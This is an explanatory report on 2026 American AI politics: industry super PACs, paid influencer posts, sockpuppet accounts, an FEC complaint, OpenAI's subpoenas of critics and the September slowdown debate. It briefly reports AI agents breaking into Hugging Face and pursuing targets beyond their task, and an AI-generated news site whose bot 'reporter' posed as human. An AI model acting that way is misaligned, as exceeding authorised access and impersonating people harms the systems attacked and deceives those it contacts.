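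Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but the questions also differed. A voter can name several major factors without ranking any of them first, and the exit poll question combined AI with data centers. Forty-three cities voted that day to restrict data centers, which residents often blame for higher electricity bills. Someone angry about electricity bills may have no opinion on whether a developer should test its models for the ability to help with biological weapons. The polls show that voters would probably tolerate stricter safety rules, but they are weaker evidence that voters will reward politicians for passing them.

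Leading the Future was losing donors before the vote. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but backed out in September, which NDTV Profit attributes to massive pushback from OpenAI's employees after the Bores race. In mid-October, Conway, the only Democrat among the group's named funders, distanced himself from it and said through a spokesman that he would not donate again. OpenAI had begun to support stronger state safety measures and mandatory federal reviews of the most capable models, so Brockman, its president, was funding a campaign that no longer matched the company's stated policy.

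### Win rates, access and fear

About 85 percent of the congressional candidates that Leading the Future supported won seats, compared with about 59 percent of Public First's, but this is very weak evidence of influence because a group can get a high win rate by choosing candidates who would have won anyway. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that AI-related super PACs mostly support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win. Public First took on harder races, including Bores's, which partly explains its lower rate.

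Winning candidates may also disagree with the groups that backed them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulation. Public First, which wanted him to take that position, had also advertised for him, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption. McAdams, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails to ensure AI development "happens carefully and transparently."

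Donations can buy influence even when they don't change who wins an election. According to Astral Codex Ten, an official with no strong view on a technical bill will probably take a call from a group that helped in the last campaign before a stranger's. This favors opponents of regulation, because a bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, while a few well-placed allies may be enough to stop or weaken it. After the election, Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, reminded advocates of the Senate's 60-vote threshold.

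Fear is harder to detect, since legislators rarely announce that they have dropped an idea for a bill. Bores wrote during his campaign that Democratic leaders had told candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. If so, the threat had some effect, but he was raising money against the network at the time and named no one who had received the advice. The advice would also have made sense for candidates who thought voters cared more about prices.

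Other evidence suggests that the threat weakened after June. By July, Citation Needed, which tracks the network's filings, had recorded $8 million spent opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans. Think Big spent roughly that much on Bores, so the network had attacked almost nobody else. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to repeat such a campaign. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favors regulation, said that politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of the network. Calvin has an interest in saying so, but other lawmakers acted as if he was right. A month after Bores lost, Representative Jay Obernolte joined Lori Trahan in sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and let the federal government suspend a dangerous model. Leading the Future had spent about $259,000 supporting Obernolte, but this did not stop him from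 proposing stricter rules than California's, though the bill also included the preemption that the network wanted.

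## Undisclosed messaging and legal demands against advocates

A super PAC's advertisement must name the committee behind it, so voters in Manhattan could find out who was attacking Alex Bores. Other messages that served the industry's side in 2025 and 2026 did not name their backers. Reporters connected several of them to contractors or allies of Leading the Future, on evidence ranging from an admission to suggestive timing.

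Much of this evidence comes from Tyler Johnston, who has a stake in the dispute. He founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI companies' conduct and produced a 50-page report on OpenAI's history, according to Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025, and he says the political operation he was investigating used an anonymous account to attack him. These are good reasons to check his work, and outsiders can check much of it because he relied on public web pages.

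### Paid posts about China

In April 2026 the marketing agency SM4 began offering influencers $5,000 per video to warn their followers about Chinese AI. Its client was Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm. SM4 approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who specializes in influencers and politics, according to the newsletter Obsolete. She exposed the campaign in Wired in May. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* recounts that an SM4 employee and several popular creators had also described the offers to Wired.

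The campaign had begun with milder posts, in which lifestyle creators praised American innovation. Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, posted on April 1 that the country should invest in its own technology. She marked the post as an advertisement but did not say who had paid for it. The post's text now names Build American AI as a partner.

The sample script for the China videos had the creator say she had just learned that China was trying hard to overtake the United States in AI, and that if it succeeded, it might get her children's data and jobs that belonged in America. The agency wanted women who post about family life to left-leaning audiences, according to *The Influence Machine*. Such viewers might well have distrusted the same message from a super PAC funded by venture capitalists, so the lack of disclosure matters. The script also argued the case about China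 poorly, because a family's privacy depends mostly on which apps it uses and how well companies guard its records, and much less on which country has the best model.

OpenAI and Palantir both denied funding Build American AI. But in June the group's director, Nathan Leamer, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter, and OpenAI repeated its denial. Leamer may have been referring loosely to Greg Brockman, who says he and his wife gave to Leading the Future in a personal capacity. Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors, so the public can't check who funded it.

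The group also advertised more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found from Google and Meta data that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to recruit them, or about a dollar per supporter. The advertisements asked people to leave their contact details to help the American industry "beat China." People who did so did not necessarily have a view on whether states should regulate frontier models. Transformer adds that the safety side also describes itself in flattering terms. Public First Action says it is fighting "Big Tech," but its only disclosed donor at the time was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

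### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received an email from someone named Michael Chen asking for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen wrote for The Wire by Acutus, a news site that had launched in late December. He had already written the headline, his questions were loaded, and he would accept only written answers. Calvin passed the email to Johnston, who could find no trace of such a reporter and published his findings in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*.

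Johnston began with Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It classified the email and 69 percent of the site's 94 articles as entirely AI-generated, another 28 percent of the articles as partly AI-generated, and only three articles as human-written. Its makers say it almost never mistakes human writing for AI writing. Even if they are right, its results cannot show whether the site has no reporters or has reporters who let AI write up their notes.

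The site's own code was better evidence. Its pages sent every visitor's browser parts of the private interface that the operators used to make articles. These included a box for background information for the AI to use, a button labeled "Generate Story Draft," and references to an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent." Anyone could also open the site's database, which recorded how each story was made. An automated reviewer flagged problems in the drafts, and someone typically cleared all of them within 44 seconds and published the story 10 seconds later. The reviewer rated 42 of the stories overall as still needing revision.

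This amounts to proof that software wrote most of the site. Michael Chen was very likely software too, though a person could have pasted an AI-written message into an email. Chen had also written to other people, and PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes a message from him in February about "anti-AI radicalism." Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, shared his thoughts on hiring with the site and later described it as the work of independent journalists.

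Finding out who was behind the site required more inference.

| Connection | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Acutus and Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm | The firm's president promoted the site, and articles favored its clients | Circumstantial |
| Novus and Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm | Novus lists Targeted Victory as a client | Documented |
| Targeted Victory and Leading the Future | Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded the network | Documented |
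| Leading the Future and Acutus | The network said that one of its vendors had apparently used the site | Largely admitted, but without naming the vendor |
| OpenAI and Acutus | OpenAI's president helped fund the network | No direct link shown |

The circumstantial evidence linking Novus to Acutus is fairly strong. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus. Patrick Hynes, Novus's president, had written one of them and reposted another. Acutus quoted Hynes praising the housing policy of New Hampshire's governor, which suited a home builders' association that Novus represents. Acutus also attacked the companies that manage prescription drug benefits, 10 days before President Trump signed a reform of that business. The drug makers' trade group, another Novus client, had lobbied for the reform. All this would make sense if Novus ran the site or if it was only one of the site's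 customers.

Targeted Victory's place in the network is much clearer. Leamer is a former vice president of the firm, and Build American AI's president, Jill Barclay, is a former managing director. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* also found that a Targeted Victory executive had set up an earlier nonprofit, American Resolve, which spent more than three-quarters of its money with the firm in 2022 and 2023. Leamer's Digital First Project, which ran advertisements against TikTok in 2023, was part of American Resolve, so the consultants had some experience of campaigning about a Chinese threat through a nonprofit with a different name.

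Leading the Future replied that it had never heard of Acutus before the article appeared. In a statement reproduced by Obsolete, it said that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge" and that it had dismissed the vendor. The statement confirmed the main part of Johnston's suspicion, that somebody working for the network had used the site, but did not reveal which articles the vendor had arranged or who had asked for them. The network may not have known what the vendor was doing. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) points out that a chain of consultants lets those who pay for a campaign disown it, sometimes truthfully.

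Johnston went beyond his evidence when he wrote that OpenAI itself appeared to be funding the site. Brockman's donations to a super PAC are not company money, and nobody has shown that he or OpenAI knew about Acutus. In *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, Landymore called the links to the company circumstantial and "not a smoking gun." OpenAI did not answer his questions.

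Acutus attracted almost no readers and had published nothing new by August, according to Plagiarism Today. But it could still do harm. John Sherman, a safety advocate, had said on his podcast that people would burn down data centers if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus named the clients of his video production firm and reported asking each of them whether they would keep working with him. According to the article, one said privately that it had already stopped. A critic who also runs a business could reasonably fear such emails to clients, even if nobody reads the resulting story.

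### "Doomers are dumb" and "Jonathan Doomer"

In July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers, an account called "Doomers are dumb" appeared on X. It posted ordinary jokes until Build American AI began campaigning publicly in October, then started mocking people who fear AI. It regularly argued with "Jonathan Doomer," an account whose persona said he had quit his job to warn the world about AI. Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, found that the two accounts had started posting about AI on the same day, and linked both to Leading the Future's network.

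The worst posts came from "Jonathan Doomer," the supposed safety advocate. One showed an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911." Two weeks later, somebody attacked Sam Altman's home with a Molotov cocktail. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane was among the industry figures who blamed the attack on inflammatory talk by "doomers." If industry allies were running the "Jonathan Doomer" account, they were producing some of the rhetoric that the industry blamed on its critics.

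The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, went further in *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*. That headline is hard to justify, because the rifle slogan is a stock joke on American gun owners' signs and the same account boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centers' air conditioning. Lorenz and Johnston themselves describe the accounts as attacking and parodying opponents. Parody can still mislead people who take it seriously, but it is different from a call to violence.

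The shared starting date is good evidence that the same people ran both accounts. The match with Build American AI's calendar is weaker evidence, since many people took up the subject of AI that autumn. The Tech Oversight Project also says that almost everyone spreading the posts was affiliated with Leading the Future, including its co-leader Josh Vlasto, and that OpenAI's Jason Kwon shared them too. Sharing a joke does not prove that someone paid for it, but it is odd that such well-connected people shared posts that few others did.

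In a June post on policy and political advocacy, OpenAI said that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations," and that no outside group spoke for the company. Wired reported that Lehane had helped set up the network, though he told the magazine that he was not involved in its daily operations. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional staff routinely say what "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. OpenAI's and Kasten's accounts may both be accurate, since a company can benefit from a group's reputation as its voice without directing the group.

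### The shell-company complaint

Federal law requires a super PAC to report whom it pays as well as who funds it. On May 5, 2026, Campaign Legal Center (2026) complained to the Federal Election Commission that Leading the Future's two main spending committees had evaded this rule.

| | Think Big (Democrats) | American Mission (Republicans) |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending reported | $6.7 million | $4.4 million |
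| Main payee | Lantern Production Consultants LLC | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC |
| Paid to it | $6.5 million | $4.1 million |
| Payee formed | October 30, 2025 | October 30, 2025 |
| Payee's address | Mailbox service in Nevada | Mailbox service in Nevada |

Neither company had a website. Lantern had no other known client, and Summit Ridge's only other known client was American Mission's sister committee in Florida. Yet Think Big reported buying polling, research, television advertisements, direct mail and several kinds of consulting from Lantern, which was only a few months old.

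These facts come from the committees' own reports and public records, so they are hard to dispute, but the legal conclusion is less certain. A 1983 commission opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign allows a committee to list a vendor without listing the vendor's subcontractors. The commission reached that conclusion because the vendor was separate from the campaign, bargained with it at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge meet none of these conditions and merely pass money on to the firms that do the work. The super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they followed the law, according to *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026).

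The commission has punished such arrangements before. Louis "Woody" Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, admitted routing payments through his media firm to hide that he had used a company connected to the white supremacist David Duke. But in 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about one of Donald Trump's committees, partly because they read the disclosure rule more narrowly. The commission has six seats and needs four votes to investigate, so three commissioners can block a case. By September 2024, such votes had stalled almost 30 investigations of Trump's campaign that the agency's lawyers had recommended, according to ABC News' *A new mystery firm enters Trump's orbit*.

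The motive for hiding payees may have been fairly mundane. Political consultants usually work for one party, and Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that some might not want to be seen serving a network that supports both. The group made similar complaints about a Texas Republican's campaign and a super PAC active in Democratic primaries, neither of which involved AI. Still, hidden payees make other claims harder to check. If everyone in the network listed their subcontractors, outsiders might be able to identify the vendor that used Acutus.

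### OpenAI's subpoenas

Encode and the Midas Project were in conflict with OpenAI before any of these stories appeared. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, had sued the company over its plan to become a more conventional business. In April 2025, OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing him of making it "his project to take down OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2025). That summer, OpenAI's lawyers began sending subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticized it.

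A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. In an American civil case, a party's lawyers can usually issue one to an outsider without asking a judge first. The outsider can object, but doing so generally means paying a lawyer.

OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to Particle News. Six had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a brief supporting Musk's side. OpenAI asked who funded them and requested all their communications about Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Calvin received two subpoenas in August, one for Encode and one in his own name. Calvin and others said the company also sought their private messages about SB 53, the California disclosure bill that Encode was then supporting. Johnston said OpenAI asked the Midas Project for its communications with journalists, congressional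 offices and former OpenAI employees.

Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, said that the company was preserving evidence and was not suing Encode or Calvin. He said it wanted to learn whether groups that had suddenly become active against it were coordinating with Musk or taking competitors' money. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only suggested ways to align the bill with other rules.

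This explanation is partly reasonable, because OpenAI had accused Musk of running a campaign against it, and whether he was paying its critics was relevant to the case. Encode, the San Francisco Foundation and the Midas Project all denied taking his money. Johnston said he would have told OpenAI so if it had asked, and that he had criticized Musk's AI company more harshly than OpenAI. A company in a lawsuit can fairly want more than an informal denial, but a demand limited to money and messages from Musk, Meta and their associates would have answered the question. It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed a small nonprofit's conversations with reporters or its strategy on a state bill. Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic.

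OpenAI had defeated Musk at trial by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). The nonprofits were not on trial, so the win did not by itself show that OpenAI's suspicions about them were correct.

The demands affected the recipients long before then. Several said that legal work had slowed them down. Johnston, the Midas Project's only employee, said that insurers had refused to cover the organization because of news reports about the subpoena. Some of that publicity came from the recipients' own decision to speak out, though they would have had nothing to publicize if OpenAI had not sent the demands. Johnston suggested that, like intimidation, making a group uninsurable is a way to constrain its speech.

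He and Calvin continued to speak out, exposing Acutus eight months later, but both had already shown that they were willing to fight a large company in public. A group that dropped a campaign to avoid a subpoena would have little reason to say so.

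## The reaction to the slowdown calls of September 2026

In its subpoenas, OpenAI treated its nonprofit critics as a possible front for a rich competitor. A year later, President Trump's allies made a broader version of that accusation against AI safety advocates. By then, employees and chief executives of the leading AI companies were themselves asking for slower development.

### From the July letter to Amodei's essay

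On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for slowing automated AI development. That month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. In seven posts on X, he wrote that both companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives." According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), the thread had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as the safety researcher Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that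 the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent.

Coxon revealed no secrets. When Wired asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he also rejects the word "whistleblower" and says he only repeated in public what researchers say in private. His warning was a forecast of what competition would lead companies to do, so its strength depends on the reasoning behind it.

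Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had pursued targets unrelated to their task. The agents did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

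Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where antitrust law was an obstacle. He wanted governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Training would continue under this plan. Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weaker ones available then. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

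OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and said his company would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but that research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead hold back new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's proposal would protect people from misuse of a released model, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from an internal test. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that none of the companies had named a model it would delay.

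### Trump, Vance and Huang

On September 14, Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX." He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, which he said pleased only China, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him (Stan, *‘I am the Hoax Buster’*, 2026).

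Trump also took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. His administration had blocked the company's Fable model in June over cybersecurity concerns. Concern about hacking does not imply concern about an AI takeover, but the government had still judged a model too dangerous to release, which is the kind of decision advocates want the law to provide for.

He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." His adviser David Sacks, a venture investor, accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture to shield Anthropic from newer rivals. The two claims conflict, since rules that would bankrupt Anthropic could hardly also entrench it.

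Vice President JD Vance was more measured. He said the companies' requests felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse," according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). But IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged risks and wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules to address them. Two days later, The Tribune's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation* quoted him as saying, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." He added that everyone he knew thought Amodei was sincere and not seeking regulatory capture.

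Vance had a point, since a company that finds its own model frightening can delay it without a law. But one company's delay does not stop its competitors, and Amodei argues for regulation because it would bind companies that refuse to cooperate.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Trump phoned him during a live interview at a technology conference in Los Angeles run by the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Huang put the call on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over," according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*.

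Trump's senior staff were less confident. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, described officials meeting almost daily for months to plan possible safeguards. The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out* summarizes the Journal's account. In May, Sacks called Trump at the last minute and persuaded him to drop an executive order that would have tightened oversight of new models. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then began the meetings and eventually got Trump to sign a weaker order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, later joined them in asking for more.

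Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta supported Sacks, who has kept financial ties to a venture firm with extensive AI holdings. The officials had also discussed an industry-funded regulator, but Trump rejected it on the advice of Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk. Musk thus endorsed pacing in public while opposing a body that might have enforced it. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* also reports conflict among officials and calls the order Trump signed in June "largely toothless." Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump hosted the ceremony at which AI executives promised to regulate themselves.

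### Did a funded network organize the alarm?

Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop." Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies nonprofits, supplied much of the evidence in a thread the day after Coxon resigned. The newsletter amuse on X makes the fullest case for Sacks's view but concedes several gaps in it.

Its first piece of evidence is timing. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive article about Coxon's resignation at 7:46 p.m. Eastern time, 18 minutes before he announced it in a thread from an account with almost no history. Three professional advocates shared the thread within 15 minutes. A program officer at Coefficient Giving, one of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropic organizations, shared it about 12 minutes later.

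The newsletter then links the advocates to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable fund backed by Jaan Tallinn, who helped found Skype. In May 2021, Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, worth $124 million, in which Moskovitz also invested.

| Advocate who shared the thread | Organization | Tallinn's fund, 2025 recommendations according to amuse on X |
|---|---|---|
| Nathan Calvin | Encode AI | $516,000 |
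| Peter Wildeford | AI Policy Network | None given; $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project | More than $2 million |

Wildeford does not work for the AI Policy Institute, which polled Californians on SB 1047. The institute may be related to his employer, but the newsletter does not say how, so that grant can't be counted as money for his employer without more evidence. The figures are also recommendations to donors, which don't prove that the money was paid. The link to Kokotajlo's group is the best supported, because the AI Futures Project itself names the fund as one of its main funders.

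Later reporting strengthened the claim that Coxon had help. The technology publication Pirate Wires obtained an email in which a communications firm, DEY, tried to book an interview for him on September 9. On the same day, a Fox News host asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out." He answered, "Not at all." RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) reports that he later told the Washington Post that no organization had helped him promote the announcement before he posted it, though he had gathered about 10 people in a group chat to spread it. Coxon may have thought the Fox question was about his decision to resign, but his answer was misleading at best if it applied to the publicity.

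Coxon told the Journal that he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and safety advocates for advice. Those people quickly amplified his posts. The publicity was organized, at least in part, by people who already agreed with him, some of whom work for employers that share donors. Anyone planning to criticize two of the world's richest companies would be wise to get such help. Advance briefings are also routine in journalism, and the Journal's 18-minute lead shows only that someone arranged one.

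The evidence does not show that the donors planned any of this. Amuse on X admits that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. DEY's clients include both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and Timnit Gebru, who criticized the 2023 pause letter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Hiring the firm is therefore weak evidence that its clients belong to one movement.

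Sacks went further and suggested that Coxon may have joined Anthropic already intending to resign. RedState reported that Coxon had been there for about four months, while one commentator argued that it was less than two. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reported that he had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, another Moskovitz foundation. But a former colleague at OpenAI described him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocial about safety, and a friend had once tried and failed to talk him out of pretraining work. This history would be unusual for someone the movement had been preparing since 2022.

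The early investments in Anthropic are harder to interpret. Tallinn and Moskovitz would gain if new rules protected Anthropic's market position and lose if pacing reduced its growth. Coxon's thread also attacked Anthropic by name, which was very likely unwelcome while the company was preparing to go public.

Reposts from a few advocates cannot explain more than 100 million views in a day, though a network could give a thread its first few thousand readers. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* jokes that if money could buy that kind of attention, the AI industry would have a better image. The thread also came after the Hugging Face attack and a letter from more than a thousand insiders, and neither depended on who reposted Coxon.

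### The finances of the safety groups

The three recommendations in the table total more than $4.1 million, about a twelfth of the $50.3 million that Leading the Future's main committee reported raising in half a year, according to HR NEWS. But safety groups have raised far more than $4.1 million for elections. Dossier's *The ‘Trust and Safety’ Regime Wants Its Power Back*, an article hostile to these groups, cites an Axios count showing that they had spent $48 million on congressional races. The article also reports that Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its nonprofit.

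By April, six individuals had given directly to Public First's super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. They included Leike, who now leads alignment work at Anthropic, and Peter Lofgren, a researcher there. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave the most, $500,000. He told Transformer that the network's use of anonymous donations "seems pretty standard."

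Funding matters most for the evaluators. Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example of the outsiders who would work inside AI companies. Sacks said METR was closely tied to Anthropic's investors and employees. Joe Benton, for one, moved there from Anthropic's safety team in late August. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a loop in which donors support evaluators, evaluators publicize alarming incidents, subsidized journalists report them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. It also compares the evaluators to people who policed speech on social media.

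When an evaluator has private access to a company's systems, nobody else can check its findings, so its independence is a fair concern. The government could address this by barring evaluators from taking money from a company's investors, or by employing its own evaluators. The industry-funded regulator that Trump turned down might also have addressed the concern.

### The Model Republic study of the backlash

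Tyler Johnston, the safety campaigner who had investigated Acutus, argued in the newsletter Model Republic that the talk of a coordinated campaign was itself largely a campaign by people close to the industry (Johnston, 2026, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*).

Using keyword searches and AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 posts from X and identified dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. They included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult," connecting AI safety to the "woke left," attacking METR, and arguing that existing liability law could replace regulation. All nine became much more common after Coxon resigned.

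Many of the most active accounts belonged to organizations with a stake in the outcome or to people connected with them. They included Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast, the White House and a dark money group called Alliance for the Future. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's demand for "Americanism, not effective altruism." But Johnston also found frequent posters with no known connection to the industry, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and a few people on the left who consider the warnings industry hype.

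The study is good evidence that prominent opponents of regulation made these attacks and made them more often in September. It is much weaker evidence of coordination. People interested in AI posted more about it after a thread with 170 million views, so a sudden rise in attacks would be likely even without planning. A comparison with safety advocates' posts over the same days would help show whether the attacks were coordinated or just part of the general increase in posting.

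Johnston looked for accounts that were promoting the backlash, so his sample cannot be used to estimate what share of all such criticism came from the industry. Keyword searches miss critics who use different words and can pick up people who quote a phrase to mock it. Sorting thousands of posts with AI will also produce some errors, though probably not enough to change which groups were prominent.

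Thayer and Johnston, who were on opposite sides, each found that people with shared views and related funding had promoted the same message at the same time, and each suspected a plan. Coxon's group chat is direct evidence of organized promotion, and so, on the industry's side, are the paid influencers and the vendor who used Acutus. This evidence does not show that everyone who repeated either side's message was insincere.

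Some critics fit neither network. Matthew Petti, for example, argued in the libertarian magazine Reason that the safety movement would leave an unaccountable monopoly in control of AI and deprive the public of tools to defend itself. He also doubted that a system smarter than people could simply override human institutions. Even if every account in Johnston's sample had been paid, these objections would still need an answer.

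### Is existing liability law enough?

The most substantive attack concerned liability. On September 13, Sacks told the AI companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, and warned that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He also rejected a regulatory approval process that would take priority over product liability, according to the Ukrainian site Racurs.

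One advantage of liability is that officials don't have to predict which dangers will matter or which safeguards will work, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to find out for itself. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal documents. The threat of damages may work better than a detailed rule when the victim and the cause are clear, as with a faulty medical chatbot or an agent that deletes a customer's records.

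The Hugging Face attack was an early test of this approach. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI, California's attorney general served the company with an investigative subpoena, and the Federal Trade Commission began investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the newsletter thezvi. But damages depend on the harm that occurred, so a developer can take a large risk and owe almost nothing if little harm results. This attack did very little harm.

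If a risky release does cause harm, the damage may exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage and the developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the developer can lose no more than its $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. If a safeguard that removed the risk cost $20 billion, society would gain from it, but the developer would save money by going without. A start-up with few assets would have even less reason to pay for it. No one could sue over the extinction that Coxon and Hubinger fear, because no one would be left to bring or hear a claim.

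Amodei's figure of hundreds of billions is less than the market value of the largest developers, but market value is not cash, and it would collapse after a disaster on that scale.

Victims must also prove what caused the harm. Someone whose hospital lost power in a cyberattack would have to find out that the attackers used AI, identify the model, and show that it made a difference. The developer may hold the only records, or have none if the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers. The developer can also blame the criminals. Much of the damage from a cyberattack would be purely financial, and American courts often refuse to make a defendant compensate strangers for such losses. If victims can prove their case only one time in four, the threat of damages is only about a quarter as strong.

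Another problem is that a major lawsuit takes years, while Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months. A lawsuit can deter executives before it ends, but only if they expect it and care about a judgment that may come long after they have won or lost the race with their competitors.

Rules can fill some of these gaps without replacing liability. Incident reports would help victims prove what happened, and a court could compare a company's conduct with its published safety plan. As Sacks argued, an approval process could weaken liability if companies could use the government's permission as a defense in court, but Congress can rule out that defense by law. One observer of a Senate hearing on rogue AI that month, quoted by thezvi, had the impression that every senator present wanted both tougher liability and new legislation.

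The argument would also be more convincing if opponents of regulation had defended liability earlier. Many fought the liability provisions in SB 1047, and in March the White House itself warned Congress against open-ended liability for AI developers.

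## The charge that Anthropic uses fear to win favorable rules

Sacks had been accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture for almost a year before the argument over pacing. He claims the company exaggerates the dangers of AI so that governments will write rules its competitors cannot afford to follow. Companies in other industries have often done similar things, and economists have a theory about it.

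### From Stigler to Andreessen

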